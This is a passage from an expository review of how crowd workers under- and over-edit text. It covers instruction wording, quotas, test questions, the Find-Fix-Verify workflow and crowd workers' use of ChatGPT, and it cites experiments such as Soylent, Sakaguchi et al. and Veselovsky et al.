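In one case from the Soylent tests, the wording of the request probably affected how much workers did. When users asked for a picture and proof of its licence, some workers sent only the picture. Bernstein and colleagues note that the users who got what they wanted had mentioned the licence in the title of the request. A worker who read a title about finding a picture could reasonably believe the job was done once they had found one, but looked lazy to the user waiting for the proof.

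A task can also force people to make changes they don't think are needed. In the picture-description experiment by Little and colleagues, workers had to alter the text before they could submit it. Anyone who changed one word of a good description would have looked like a Lazy Turker, even though they were, strictly speaking, over-editing.

Dividing a job into small pieces makes such misunderstandings more likely. Alkhatib and colleagues warn that workers lose the context they need as tasks get smaller. People then interpret the same task differently and edit neighbouring paragraphs inconsistently. The workers who changed the triple dashes in the draft research paper had no way of knowing that the author liked them, whereas a colleague of the author might have known or could have asked.

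Missing information of this kind seems the best explanation for much over-editing. It applies to volunteers and professionals as well as to paid crowds, and it gives a reason why someone would type nine extra words for no extra pay. It also explains why the same edit can be welcome in one setting and a nuisance in another. Soylent's proofreading tool gives the author a menu of up to five alternative wordings for each error. The worker with the ten adjectives also offered alternatives, but typed them straight into the sentence. That worker would have done the job well if the request had asked for a list of synonyms.

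The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence about under-editing because it consists of individual cases. Signalling could also account for some of them, since a worker who doesn't know what the author wants may also worry about looking idle. A worker can submit the same ten adjectives out of uncertainty about what to change or out of a wish to be seen changing something.

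## Can instructions and task design change how much workers edit?

Workers may edit too little or too much partly because they can't tell what the author wants. If so, a clearer request should reduce both faults. A requester can also ask questions that are hard to answer without reading the text, or show workers their mistakes as they go. All three changes leave one worker with the whole job. Researchers have tried all three, but mostly on tasks other than editing, and usually measured only whether workers did too little.

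### Asking for small or large edits

The best evidence on wording comes from research on grammar-correction software. In *Reassessing the Goals of Grammatical Error Correction*, Sakaguchi, Napoles and colleagues (2016) argued that such software should make sentences sound natural, instead of only fixing particular types of error. To compare the two goals, they collected corrections of 1,312 sentences written by learners of English, under two instructions. The instruction for minimal edits was to "make the smallest number of changes so that each sentence is grammatical", and the one for fluency edits was to change whatever was necessary for the sentences to pass as a native speaker's.

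Three experts, who also wrote the paper, and 14 Mechanical Turk workers edited the sentences. The workers had approval ratings of at least 95% and had first corrected five sample sentences, which the experts checked. Each group produced two corrections of every sentence under each instruction. Sakaguchi and colleagues counted a change whenever an editor inserted, deleted or replaced a word, or moved a phrase.

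Other Mechanical Turk workers then ranked versions of 300 of the sentences by how grammatical they were and how well they kept the original meaning. In the table, versions that these judges preferred have higher scores. The uncorrected sentences scored −2.925.

| Editors | Instruction | Changes per sentence | Sentences that two editors corrected identically | Judges' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
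| Experts | Minimal | About 2 | 38.7% | 0.265 |
| Mechanical Turk workers | Minimal | About 2 | 21.8% | −0.020 |
| Experts | Fluency | About 4 | 15.3% | 1.164 |
| Mechanical Turk workers | Fluency | About 7 | 5.9% | 0.976 |

Asking for fluency roughly doubled the number of changes experts made and more than tripled the number Mechanical Turk workers made. On a page of twenty sentences, an author would have about 140 of the workers' changes to review, compared with about 40 under the first instruction.

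One learner had written that "some family may feel hurt" on finding out about a genetic disorder. A worker asked for a minimal edit deleted two commas and left "some family" unchanged. Another, asked for a fluency edit, rewrote the whole sentence, changing the family to "relatives" and the disorder to "familial genetic defectiveness". These edits look like the work of a Lazy Turker and an Eager Beaver, but each worker had shifted toward the kind of edit requested.

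The judges preferred fluency edits to minimal ones, but the difference between their scores for the experts' fluency edits and the workers' was not statistically significant. The workers made about three more changes per sentence than the experts without measurably improving the result. This is the closest thing to a measurement of over-editing by paid crowd workers, although it isn't a rate. Someone who begins a sentence in a different but equally good way may have to change several later words to match.

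Workers given the minimal instruction made about as many changes as the experts, but the judges ranked the workers' sentences lower. The workers had probably missed some mistakes or changed things that were already correct. An instruction can limit how many changes workers make without helping them choose the right ones.

The judges' preference doesn't mean that authors should always ask for fluency. The judges ranked single sentences they had not written, and nobody asked the learners which version they wanted. For a learner who only wanted the grammar corrected, many fluency edits would be over-editing, even if they read well.

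Sakaguchi and colleagues also suggest that the form of a task can limit the size of edits. In most earlier collections, editors had to label every error with a type, such as a wrong preposition. They argue that this pushed editors towards mistakes that were easy to name and away from awkward phrasing. Requiring labels might also restrain Eager Beavers, since each extra change would need a label, but simply asking for few changes seems to work better. In the collections that Sakaguchi and colleagues examined, editors who labelled errors made more changes than those who followed the minimal instruction without labelling anything. Different people did the two jobs, so the comparison is rough.

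Nobody in this experiment received a vague request such as "proofread this sentence", so the results don't measure how much better either instruction works than a vague one. The workers had also passed a screening for willingness to follow directions, so a requester who posts the same instruction to anyone on the site might see a smaller effect.

Some of the same researchers later treated fluency as the standard for correction software. *JFLEG* (Napoles, Sakaguchi and Tetreault, 2017) introduced a new collection of fluency edits for testing such software. An editor who made only minimal corrections would appear to have done too little by that standard.

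### Setting a quota

Some requesters ask for a number of changes instead of describing the result they want. Soylent's proofreading tool asked workers to mark "at least one phrase or sentence" that needed editing. A worker who wants to do as little as possible will stop once they meet this minimum, as some seem to have done in Ho and colleagues' typo experiment. Bernstein and colleagues, who built Soylent, did not test whether its quota had this effect. The tool combined the marks of several workers, so it could locate many errors even if each worker marked only one.

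A higher quota doesn't solve the problem, because the requester doesn't know how many mistakes each paragraph has. Suppose a requester asks for at least five corrections in every paragraph, and a worker who can recognise every mistake makes exactly five. If a paragraph has ten mistakes, the worker leaves five, which is 50% under-editing. If the next paragraph has two mistakes, the worker has to invent three more corrections to meet the quota, which is 60% over-editing.

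Even a quota of one edit forces workers to make a needless change when the text is already correct, which could happen often with single sentences. When the two experts in Sakaguchi and colleagues' experiment agreed on a minimal edit, half the time they had both left the sentence unchanged. Requesters could let workers answer that nothing needs changing, but that answer takes even less effort than correcting "comradeship", so requesters would need another way to tell whether the worker has read the text.

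### Requirements that workers miss

Workers can also do too little because they miss part of the request. Some sent Soylent's users a picture without proof of its licence. In the Human Macro tests, misunderstandings typically occurred when a request contained two requirements.

Users can easily put every requirement in the title, as the successful users did with the licence, but there is little evidence that this works. Users chose their own titles, and only three people wrote a request for this task, one of them a researcher on the project. Those who mentioned the licence in the title may also have written clearer instructions below it.

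The Human Macro had other features that might prevent misunderstandings. Users could preview the task as a worker would see it and try it on one sentence or paragraph before paying for the rest. The form also suggested that users give an example of the text before and after the change. Bernstein and colleagues call examples an effective way to clarify a request, but they did not compare requests with and without them.

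Gutheim and Hartmann tested similar features in a system called Fantasktic, as summarised in *WingIt* (Manam and Quinn, 2018). Workers gave better answers when requesters wrote the task using a guided form. Previews for requesters and automatically generated tutorials for workers made no difference. A preview may do little because requesters already know what they meant, so they are unlikely to notice what is missing.

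Manam and Quinn let workers who found a request unclear either ask the requester a question and suggest the answer, or rewrite the instructions directly. Workers then waited up to three minutes for a reply or carried on with their best guess. They earned 10 cents for a guess the requester agreed with and 5 cents for a reasonable guess that turned out to be wrong. Manam and Quinn tested this on tasks in which workers looked up facts, and report better results than without it.

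Manam and Quinn also classify the ways a request can be unclear. One is that the requester hasn't said what to do if the search finds nothing, for example if no phone of the requested model costs less than $100. A proofreader given a paragraph with no errors likewise hasn't been told what to do. Asking the requester could also prevent some over-editing. For example, workers who disliked the triple dashes in the draft research paper could have asked whether the author wanted to keep them.

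Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2021), in *In Search of Ambiguity*, looked for such problems before the main work began. In their example, a worker asked whether a picture contains a dog may wonder whether to count a wolf or a toy dog. They paid workers to find pictures that the instructions didn't clearly cover. The requester decided how to label some of these and added them to the instructions. In tests on six image-labelling tasks, other workers then labelled pictures more accurately, and the ambiguous examples helped more than randomly chosen ones.

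An author could do the same for editing by asking a few workers which changes they were unsure about, then stating which of those to make and which to leave alone. Examples of what to leave alone seem especially promising against over-editing, because they give workers information they can't get from the text. But the experiments by Manam and Quinn and by Pradhan and colleagues didn't involve editing, so they offer only indirect support for this.

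### Questions that force workers to read

Clear instructions don't help if workers don't read the text they are given. Kittur, Chi and Suh (2008) encountered this problem in *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk*, when they paid workers 5 cents to rate a Wikipedia article. Workers scored the article from 1 to 7 on qualities such as accuracy, neutrality and structure. They also had to write what improvements it needed, mainly so the researchers could check whether they had read it carefully.

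In the first version of the task, 58 workers sent in 210 ratings of 14 articles. Nearly half of the comments were useless. Some workers wrote "None" or "well written", and others pasted the same suggestion under every article they rated. The ratings also agreed only weakly with those of experienced Wikipedia administrators.

Kittur and colleagues then added four questions before the rating. Workers had to count the article's references, images and sections, and give four to six keywords summarising its contents. This time 124 workers submitted 277 ratings.

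| | First version | With the added questions |
|---|---|---|
| Useless comments | 48.6% | 2.5% |
| Ratings that took under a minute | 30.5% | 6.5% |
| Median time | 1 min 30 s | 4 min 6 s |
| Correlation with administrators' ratings | 0.50 | 0.66 |

Kittur and colleagues designed the questions so that faking a believable answer would take as much effort as doing the job honestly. They note that workers may also have taken the questions as a sign that someone would check their answers. The experiment can't separate these two effects.

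Some of the improvement may come from how the researchers measured it. Counting references takes time, so the median time would have risen even if nobody had read more carefully. They also asked for different comments in the two versions. "Well written" is useless when the question is about improvements, but it may be the honest opinion of someone who read a good article.

The worst workers may also have stayed away from the second version, but that can't explain the whole improvement. In the first version, eight people sent in 90 of the 123 ratings that Kittur and colleagues flagged as suspect. The other 50 workers sent in at most 120 ratings, and 33 of those, more than a quarter, were suspect. In the second version, no more than 9% of ratings had a useless comment or took under a minute.

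A requester could use similar questions in proofreading, for example by asking for keywords before the worker starts to edit. A worker who planned to correct "comradeship" without reading the paragraph would then save less time by not reading it. But the editing itself would be as easy to skip as before, because someone can read a paragraph closely enough to supply keywords and still miss "is must be", or notice it and leave it alone.

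These questions don't stop an Eager Beaver, who has read the text and can answer them easily. The worker who replaced "dominant" with ten adjectives would almost certainly have answered them correctly. If Bernstein and colleagues are right that Eager Beavers want to show they have done the work, a warning that someone will check might even lead them to make more changes. Kittur and colleagues couldn't have seen this effect because their workers had no text to edit.

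### Test questions with feedback

*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) studies tasks in which nobody knows how much work an item needs until someone has done it. Proofreading is like this, since a paragraph may have two mistakes or ten. In the experiments, Mechanical Turk workers drew boxes around the faces in 140 photographs, each containing 1 to 14 faces.

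Workers missed a larger share of the faces and drew less accurate boxes as the number of faces in a photograph increased. The fee was higher for photographs with eight or more faces, but otherwise didn't depend on the number of faces. Hettiachchi and colleagues suggest that workers may have found the crowded photographs mentally tiring or lacked a reason to put in the extra effort.

The researchers tested several common remedies, scoring each for accuracy from 0 to 100. For each real face, the score measures how closely the worker's box matches the correct one, and a missed face counts as zero. The ordinary task scored 73.7. Matching pay to the number of faces lowered the score, as did having workers add to one another's boxes. Dividing the faces among several workers did not raise it.

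Only "visible gold" helped. In this design, about one photograph in five was a test with a known answer. After submitting it, the worker saw the correct boxes next to their own, with a count of the faces they had missed and the boxes that matched no face. This raised the score to 75.5.

An improved version raised it to 79.3. Hettiachchi and colleagues gave workers more tests at the start and showed them their average score as they worked. Workers could earn bonuses for accuracy, and those who repeatedly failed the tests could not continue. Most of the gain came on photographs with many faces, where workers had previously missed the most.

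When workers got tests only at the beginning, their accuracy declined as they completed more photographs, just as it did without tests. It stayed steady when the tests continued. But many workers who encountered tests left after a few photographs, so some of the improvement may come from careless workers leaving rather than becoming more careful.

These results support using feedback to reduce under-editing, but they can't show how over-editing changed. The accuracy score averages only over real faces, so a worker who boxed every face perfectly and also boxed twenty other objects would still score 100. Workers saw how many of their boxes were wrong, which may have discouraged extra ones. But the bonuses in the improved version depended on the accuracy score, so a worker who wasn't sure whether a blur was a face had a financial reason to box it.

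To use the same method in editing, a requester would need test paragraphs with an agreed list of corrections. Hettiachchi and colleagues acknowledge that visible gold takes more work when a task has no objective measure of accuracy. A requester could still include a few paragraphs with no mistakes and show workers that any change they made to those paragraphs was unnecessary. This would give Eager Beavers direct feedback about over-editing, and none of the experiments described here gave them that.

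### Recording how people work

A requester can also leave the task as it is and look for signs of low effort in how people do it. In *Instrumenting the Crowd* (2011), Rzeszotarski and Kittur recorded workers' clicks, keystrokes, scrolling, mouse movements and pauses, and trained models to predict the quality of the work from these records. For example, a lazy worker tagging a photograph might type one tag straight after another, while a diligent worker pauses and scrolls back to look at the picture.

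The results depended on the task:

- **Ticking the nouns in a list of 40 words.** A model correctly predicted whether a submission would pass 83% of the time. Since 116 of the 185 submissions passed, a model that always predicted a pass would have been right 63% of the time.
- **Tagging photographs.** A model was right 93% of the time about whether a worker had cheated. But raters had identified only 17 cheats among 114 submissions, so always predicting honest work would have been right 85% of the time.
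- **Answering questions about a passage.** The correlation between predicted and actual scores was only 0.26, so the records accounted for about 7% of the variation.

The records were least informative when the work was mostly reading and thinking. This is a problem for proofreading, because a worker who reads a sentence and correctly leaves it alone may produce no clicks or keystrokes.

Rzeszotarski and Kittur also ran a version of the tagging task in which they asked workers to pretend to be clever cheaters and do the least that an inattentive requester would accept. Many of these workers still submitted acceptable tags. Rzeszotarski and Kittur suggest that some hadn't understood the request, or that cheating cleverly was harder than doing the job. The questions that Kittur and colleagues added to the Wikipedia task were based on the same idea, that cheating cleverly can be harder than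 doing the job.

Behaviour records could make over-editing worse if requesters used them to decide whom to pay. In the tagging task, raters gave the highest marks for quantity to "exceptional effort" and gave 3 out of 5 to an adequate amount of work. Workers were supposed to provide three to five tags per picture, but the paper's example of high-quality work, rated 4.5, has six. A model trained on such ratings will tend to favour workers who do more than the requester asked.

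### Effects on each fault

Most of these methods target workers who do too little. For tasks that involved no editing, the table lists the closest equivalents to under-editing and over-editing.

| Method | Doing too little | Doing too much |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for minimal instead of fluency edits | May have increased | Fewer changes |
| Asking for at least one correction | Increased in the typo experiment | Not measured, but forces a change to correct text |
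| Putting every requirement in the title | May have reduced | Not measured |
| Clarifying instructions with workers' help | Better results overall | No separate figure |
| Adding questions that require reading | Reduced | Not measured |
| Giving feedback on test questions | Reduced | Not measured, and the score ignored it |
| Recording behaviour | Detected | May be mistaken for diligence |

Only the request for minimal edits clearly limited how much people changed, and it may have made the corrections worse. The judges preferred the older, labelled corrections, which contained more changes, to both sets of minimal edits. Editors may have left real mistakes in place to keep the number of changes down. Or the judges, who had no definition of "grammatical", may have been rewarding sentences that sounded better. Counting the mistakes left in the older corrections and in the minimal edits would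 show which explanation is right.

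## What does splitting the work into stages prevent, and what gets through?

With a clearer request or a test question, each worker still decides how much of the text to change. Bernstein and colleagues designed Find-Fix-Verify, the workflow behind Soylent's shortening and proofreading tools, to control lazy and overeager workers by taking most of that decision away from them.

### How the stages work

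Suppose an author sends the *Of Mice and Men* paragraph to the proofreading tool. In the Find stage, ten workers read it, and each marks at least one phrase or sentence that needs editing. If at least 20% of them (two of the ten) mark the same text, that text becomes a patch.

In the Fix stage, three to five workers see the whole paragraph with one patch highlighted, such as "is must be". They rewrite the patch, and the only other text they can edit is directly around it. The tool sends out all the patches at once, so different people work on "is must be" and on the comma splice without seeing each other's changes.

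In the Verify stage, three to five new workers see the rewrites in random order. In the proofreading tool, they vote for the best one. The shortening tool needs as many usable rewrites as possible, so workers flag the bad ones, and the tool drops those that a majority flags. Nobody who worked on the Fix stage may vote.

A worker who would have corrected only "comradeship" now has to deal with "is must be", because that is the patch they received. Someone who would have reformatted the whole paragraph can no longer edit most of it. If a worker still adds ten adjectives to a patch, the voters can choose another version.

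### Which errors become patches?

An error that fewer than two workers mark goes no further, so the Find stage limits everything after it. If ten workers each have the same chance *p* of marking a phrase, and they work independently, the chance that at least two of them mark it is

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ − 10*p*(1 − *p*)⁹

The formula subtracts the chance that nobody marks the phrase and the chance that exactly one person does. The table also gives results for a stricter threshold and for a smaller group.

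| Chance that one worker marks the phrase | At least two of ten mark it | At least three of ten mark it | At least two of seven mark it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 1% | 4% |
| 20% | 62% | 32% | 42% |
| 30% | 85% | 62% | 67% |

The two-mark threshold should also hold back over-editing that comes from one worker's personal taste. Suppose a paragraph has 20 acceptable phrases, and each worker marks each of them 5% of the time. By the same calculation, about eight of the 20 would become patches if one mark were enough, but fewer than two would if two marks were required. Requiring three marks would stop almost all of this over-editing, but would also miss about two-thirds of the errors that a fifth of workers notice, compared with 38% when two marks are enough.

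The column for seven workers is probably closer to what happened in the shortening tests. The tool stopped waiting after 20 minutes if at least six Find workers had finished. Bernstein and colleagues paid 8 cents for each Find task and spent an average of 55 cents per paragraph on this stage. That pays for about seven workers, and two of them still had to agree.

Real workers don't choose which errors to mark independently. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that Lazy Turkers might prefer errors near the beginning of a paragraph, and the misspelling of "comradeship" would have stood out to anyone whose browser underlined it. Workers therefore mark the easy errors most often. If all ten workers mark only the one phrase they have to, their ten marks can produce at most five patches, however many errors the paragraph has.

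In the proofreading tests, workers in the Find stage located 33 of the 49 errors. They located all nine errors in a text of four sentences, but only five of the twelve in a text by a learner of English. Bernstein and colleagues counted an error as located if it lay anywhere inside a patch, even if nobody had marked the patch because of that error.

Of the 20 errors that the tool failed to repair, 16 were never included in a patch. Most of the under-editing therefore happened before the rewriting began, and adding Fix workers or voters could not have reduced it. A conventional grammar checker would have helped more. Microsoft Word's checker found only 15 of the 49 errors, but seven of those were among the 16 that the workers had missed.

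### What happens inside a patch

The other four errors were in patches, but workers fixed only a more noticeable error in the same patch. Assigning a patch keeps workers from picking the easiest error in the whole paragraph, but they can still fix only the easiest one they are given.

Extra Fix workers are supposed to protect against this. If three workers fail independently, all their rewrites of a patch should be bad only about 9% of the time, even at the 45% failure rate in proofreading. The tool left 4 of the 33 located errors unrepaired, or 12%. Four cases are too few to show that the calculation is wrong, but they all failed in a way it doesn't account for. When a patch contains one glaring error and one small one, workers in a hurry will all fix the glaring one, and every rewrite will still contain the small one.

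Smaller patches would leave less room for this, but there would be more patches to pay for and more places where one worker's rewrite has to fit with another's.

Locking the surrounding text limits how much an Eager Beaver can change, although Bernstein and colleagues did not count needless changes with and without the lock. It doesn't help when the patch itself was a mistake, because a Fix worker who receives an acceptable phrase is still told to revise it. The voters then compare the rewrites with each other, so they choose the best change even if the author wanted none.

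This is probably how the change to the triple dashes in the draft research paper got through. At least two Find workers must have marked the text around the dashes, and nobody after that was asked to check whether the author liked them. Requiring two marks filters out one worker's dislikes, but easily lets through those that many people share.

Soylent's proofreading tool underlines the patch and replaces the text only when the author picks an alternative from the menu. An author who wants to keep the dashes can ignore the suggestion, so the over-editing takes some of their reading time but leaves the text intact. This safeguard works because the author knows what they meant, and it is much weaker against an error they don't recognise.

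### Do workers judge better than they write?

Bernstein and colleagues say that, anecdotally, workers are better at vetting suggestions than at producing them. The Verify stage depends on this, but the shortening tests support it only weakly. The researchers graded all 126 suggested rewrites for grammar and compared the grades with the votes.

| | Ungrammatical | Grammatical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
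| Before the vote | 37 | 89 | 126 |
| Removed by voters | 19 | 15 | 34 |
| Kept | 18 | 74 | 92 |

After the vote, about 20% of the rewrites left for the author to choose from were still ungrammatical, down from 29%.

The voters made 33 mistakes, keeping 18 bad rewrites and removing 15 good ones. Bernstein and colleagues report this as 33 out of 137, or 26.1%. But 33 out of 137 is 24.1%, while 33 out of 126 is 26.2%, so the 137 is almost certainly an error.

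The vote's 26% error rate is poor for a filter because it is only slightly lower than the writers' 29%. If the tool had skipped the vote and kept every rewrite, it would have been wrong about 37 of them, and paying for the vote reduced that number by four.

More voters might not have helped much. If five people voted independently on each rewrite, each must have spotted a bad one only about half the time for the majority to catch half of them. By the same reasoning, each voter flagged a good rewrite about 30% of the time. A larger panel would lose fewer good rewrites, but the majority would still miss about half of the bad ones.

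The test may make the voters look worse than they were. They had to flag rewrites that changed the meaning as well as ungrammatical ones, but the researchers graded only grammar. Some of the 15 "good" rewrites may have been grammatical but changed the meaning, and so deserved to be rejected.

The instructions also required each voter to select at least one rewrite with significant writing problems and at least one that significantly changed the meaning. If five voters see two good rewrites, each must still flag one for its writing. At least three will then flag the same one, and the tool will drop it. A quota of one correction causes the same problem in a paragraph that has no errors.

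The proofreading tests support the claim better. Of the 62 different corrections workers suggested, 28 were ungrammatical, so a random choice would have been grammatical about 55% of the time if the bad ones were spread evenly across patches. When voters chose, the tool repaired 29 of the 33 located errors, or 88%. The gap is large, although the two percentages measure slightly different things, because a correction can be grammatical and still leave an error in place.

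The results may differ because the two tools gave voters different jobs. Voters choosing the best of five rewrites only have to pick one good version, and being wrong about the other four does no harm, whereas voters flagging bad rewrites have to judge every one correctly. The claim that workers verify better than they write may be true when they choose the best rewrite but barely true when they flag bad ones.

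An automated check again caught some errors that people missed. Word's grammar checker found only 13 of the 37 ungrammatical rewrites, but the voters had let five of those through. Together, the checker and the voters caught 24.

### Is splitting the work better than leaving it whole?

Bernstein and colleagues give two reasons for separating Find from Fix. A Lazy Turker who both finds and fixes errors will always choose the easiest one, so the hard errors will go unfixed. And if each worker edited the whole paragraph, the tool couldn't match edits that fix the same problem, so it couldn't offer the author a list of alternatives.

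A Lazy Turker can still mark only the easiest error in the Find stage and stop, but it takes just two careful workers to get an error sent to others to fix. Suppose only two of ten workers notice an error. If all ten were both finding and fixing, the error would get two rewrites, and at a failure rate of 30%, both would be bad 9% of the time. In Find-Fix-Verify, their two marks send the error to as many as five more workers. All five would fail only 0.2% of the time, if they failed independently.

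This is a good argument, but Bernstein and colleagues did not test it. They didn't give the same texts to workers who did the whole job in one stage, so we can't tell from their results how much of the tool's performance came from the split. Any system that paid dozens of people to look at a paragraph might have done well.

A fair comparison would also have to spend the same amount of money. The tool used 77 workers and $4.76 to proofread the four-sentence, 49-word text, and it repaired eight of the nine errors. At $6 an hour, that money would pay one person to study the text for more than 45 minutes. An attentive reader with that much time could well have repaired as many errors.

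In *Detecting Linked Data Quality Issues via Crowdsourcing*, Acosta, Zaveri and colleagues adapted the workflow to look for errors in DBpedia, a database of facts drawn from Wikipedia. Their reuse of the design shows that they found it practical, but not that it works better than a simpler one.

The closest thing to the missing control is a study of scanned books. Software that converts scanned pages into text makes many mistakes, especially with historical documents. *Toward the optimized crowdsourcing strategy for OCR post-correction* (2020) tested how well 753 Mechanical Turk workers corrected these mistakes in tasks that varied in structure and length. The most accurate design had two stages, used paragraph-sized passages and showed workers the scanned image, while the most efficient had one stage, used longer passages and left out the image.

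That result favours splitting when accuracy matters more than cost. But the two winning designs differed in three ways, so we can't tell from comparing them how much the second phase contributed. Correcting a scan also has a right answer, which is the text printed on the page. A worker who can see the image has little reason to wonder whether the author would prefer a different wording such as "principal theme", so Eager Beavers have much less scope than they do in proofreading.

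Another option is to keep only the Find stage. *Simple distributed text editing with Mechanical Turk* describes how Horton posted each sentence of a paper he was writing as a separate task. Four workers checked each sentence for 2 cents apiece, and Horton made the corrections himself. He found the comments very helpful, and when several workers complained about the same sentence, he knew to look at it again.

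This design deals with both faults. Every sentence gets four readers, so workers can't all focus on the errors at the top of the paragraph, as they can in Soylent's Find stage. Workers comment on the text instead of editing it, so they can't over-edit, though they can still write too many comments. The author then has to fix the errors, which Soylent's users were paying to avoid. Horton gives only his impressions, with no count of the errors found or missed, so the design is promising but untested.

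### Passing one text from worker to worker

Little and colleagues split up the work differently in their picture-description experiment. Workers improved a text one after another, with a vote after each revision. For comparison, the team had six other workers describe each picture from scratch, and used the same kind of vote to pick the best description.

Raters scored the descriptions on a scale of 1 to 10. Those that workers had improved in turn averaged 7.9, compared with 7.4 for the best of six. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but length seems to explain it. The improved descriptions averaged 336 characters and the others 241, and the advantage disappeared once Little and colleagues allowed for raters' preference for longer descriptions.

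Starting from somebody else's text did not make workers lazier, at least in terms of time spent: they took about 211 seconds on average whether they were improving a description or writing one.

Unlike in Soylent, voters in this experiment could always choose the existing version. If a worker replaced good phrases with equally good ones, voters could reject the whole revision. But if they shared the raters' taste for length, they would also favor revisions that added more than the description needed. Voting was also expensive, at 25 cents per finished description compared with 12 cents for writing.

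Another experiment by Little and colleagues shows what can go wrong when workers build on each other's output. They blurred twelve short passages until some words were illegible, and paid workers 5 cents to transcribe as much as they could. For each passage, sixteen workers took turns, each seeing the latest guesses, and another sixteen worked alone.

One passage began "Please do not touch anything in this house". By the eighth worker, the transcription began "Please do ask", followed by a statement that everything was going fine. This version was mostly wrong but made some sense, and the next eight workers left it almost unchanged. The final version had 30% of the words correct. Several people who worked alone on the same passage deciphered nearly all of it.

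In his doctoral thesis, *Programming with Human Computation*, Little (2011) describes this as getting stuck in a local maximum, a version that small changes can't improve even though a much better one exists. The later workers edited too little, but not necessarily out of laziness. One worker, commenting on a different passage, said the words already filled in made it hard to see anything else.

Across all twelve passages, the workers who built on earlier guesses got 65% of the words right and those who worked alone got 62%, which was not a significant difference. So the failure on one passage was not typical. But the same thing could happen in editing, because a wrong sentence can read smoothly. A proofreader who receives a paragraph that calls *Of Mice and Men* a movie has no more reason to question that sentence than the transcribers had to doubt a plausible guess.

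Find-Fix-Verify avoids this problem because every Fix worker starts from the author's words. If one of them turns the novel into a movie, the others don't inherit the error, and the voters have other versions to choose from. Working separately also produces more variety. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023), a review of 107 papers, lists redundant work among the ways to get diverse responses from both crowds and language models. The Find stage lacks this protection because all later workers depend on the patches it produces.

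### The price of three stages

Shortening a paragraph cost $1.41 on average: 55 cents to find about two patches, 48 cents to rewrite them and 38 cents for the votes. Proofreading cost more because the texts had more patches. Proofreading the five test texts cost $17.22, or about 59 cents for each error repaired.

Authors also had to wait. The median times for the three stages of shortening add up to just under two minutes of work, but waiting for workers to accept the tasks added 18.5 minutes. Some cases were very slow, including one technical text that took between 132 and 489 minutes per paragraph.

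Splitting the work also means that nobody reads the finished paragraph before the author does. Fix workers see the original paragraph, and voters judge the rewrites of one patch. The shortening tool then combines rewrites from different patches to reach the length the author wants. With two patches, five rewrites of each and the option of leaving either alone, there are 36 possible paragraphs, of which the workers have read only the original.

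The mismatched list in the technical text shows the result. Either worker's cut might have been fine if the other worker had made a matching one. Even careful voters could not have caught the problem by looking at each patch separately.

The stages restrain good editors as well as bad ones, so splitting the job may frustrate an expert even though it makes the work easier for an average worker. An editor who saw that the *Of Mice and Men* paragraph repeats itself, and that two of its sentences should become one, might have no way to make that change. They could mark both sentences in the Find stage, but someone else would rewrite them, and only if another Find worker had marked them too.

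### When the plan is wrong

In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018) extend this objection to crowdsourcing workflows in general, arguing that they constrain complex work. Bernstein had led the Soylent project, so the criticism comes partly from the designer of Find-Fix-Verify.

1Cademy's *Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting* (2021), a second-hand summary of the research, gives two reasons why fixed workflows keep workers from changing course. Workers can't act on a better solution even when they see one. They also lose sight of the final product, because each person can complete a step alone and thinks only about that step. Teams whose members had roles and could talk to each other adapted more easily.

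In *Flash Organizations*, Valentine, Retelny and colleagues say that Mechanical Turk-style workflows suit only goals "so simple and modular that their path can be entirely pre-defined". They propose organising crowds more like companies, with roles, teams and hierarchies that can change as the work goes on.

Some of the same researchers had earlier found advantages in fixed structure. In *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues organised paid experts into sequences of linked tasks with planned handoffs. On projects such as design, these teams needed about half the work time of teams that managed themselves. But these workers were experts with substantial tasks, and a designer who hands over a whole prototype has far more freedom than someone rewriting the phrase "is must be".

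The criticism matters more when the request is to make a paragraph "read better" than when it is to correct spelling and grammar. An author can come close to planning spelling and grammar corrections in advance, because fixing one comma splice rarely changes what the next sentence needs. But the best way to make a paragraph read better may be to delete half of it, and no one can know that before reading it.

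Some of the remedies would also help with over-editing. 1Cademy's *Supporting Adaptation in Existing Crowdsourcing Platforms* (2021) lists several of the researchers' suggestions, including a panic button for workers who think the task needs changing and a way for later workers to send a task back to an earlier stage. In Find-Fix-Verify, a Fix worker who thought the triple dashes were deliberate could then return the patch instead of rewriting it.

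A button for returning patches would need its own safeguard, because returning a patch takes less effort than fixing it. A Lazy Turker who earned the same fee either way would have an incentive to return every patch.

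## Do language models doing the same editing show the same faults?

Crowd workers gained a new way to save effort in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chatbot runs on a language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text and writes a reply to whatever the user types. A worker could paste in the requester's text and instructions, copy the reply and collect the fee.

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated how many workers did this. Around 1 June 2023 they paid people on Mechanical Turk $1 to summarise a medical abstract in about 100 words. They then ran the 46 distinct summaries through a program they had trained to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from ones people had written years earlier. The program flagged 21 summaries (46%) as more likely than not to be a model's work, and 15 (33%) as almost certainly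 so. As a check, the researchers also recorded whether workers pasted in text, and the program flagged none of the summaries from the five workers who typed everything themselves. Because there were so few summaries, even the lower figure could plausibly be anything from 20% to 45%.

A larger follow-up by Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), had similar results. They gave the same job to 168 workers on another site, Prolific, and estimated that about a third used a model. They then split 720 more workers into groups with different restrictions. About 28% of workers with no restrictions used a model, compared with 16% of those who were asked directly not to and saw the abstract only as an image, so they couldn't copy the text.

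These rates are three years old and come from summarising, so they are weak evidence of how many proofreaders use a model today. The follow-up also found that summaries that looked like a model's work kept 40% of the abstract's essential keywords, compared with 31% for the rest. A worker who pastes a task into a chatbot does about as little as a Lazy Turker, but the result may be better than honest work. If the same worker pasted in the *Of Mice and Men* paragraph, the amount of editing would depend on how heavily the model tends to edit, so even a very lazy worker could send back a heavy rewrite.

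### Find-Fix-Verify without the crowd

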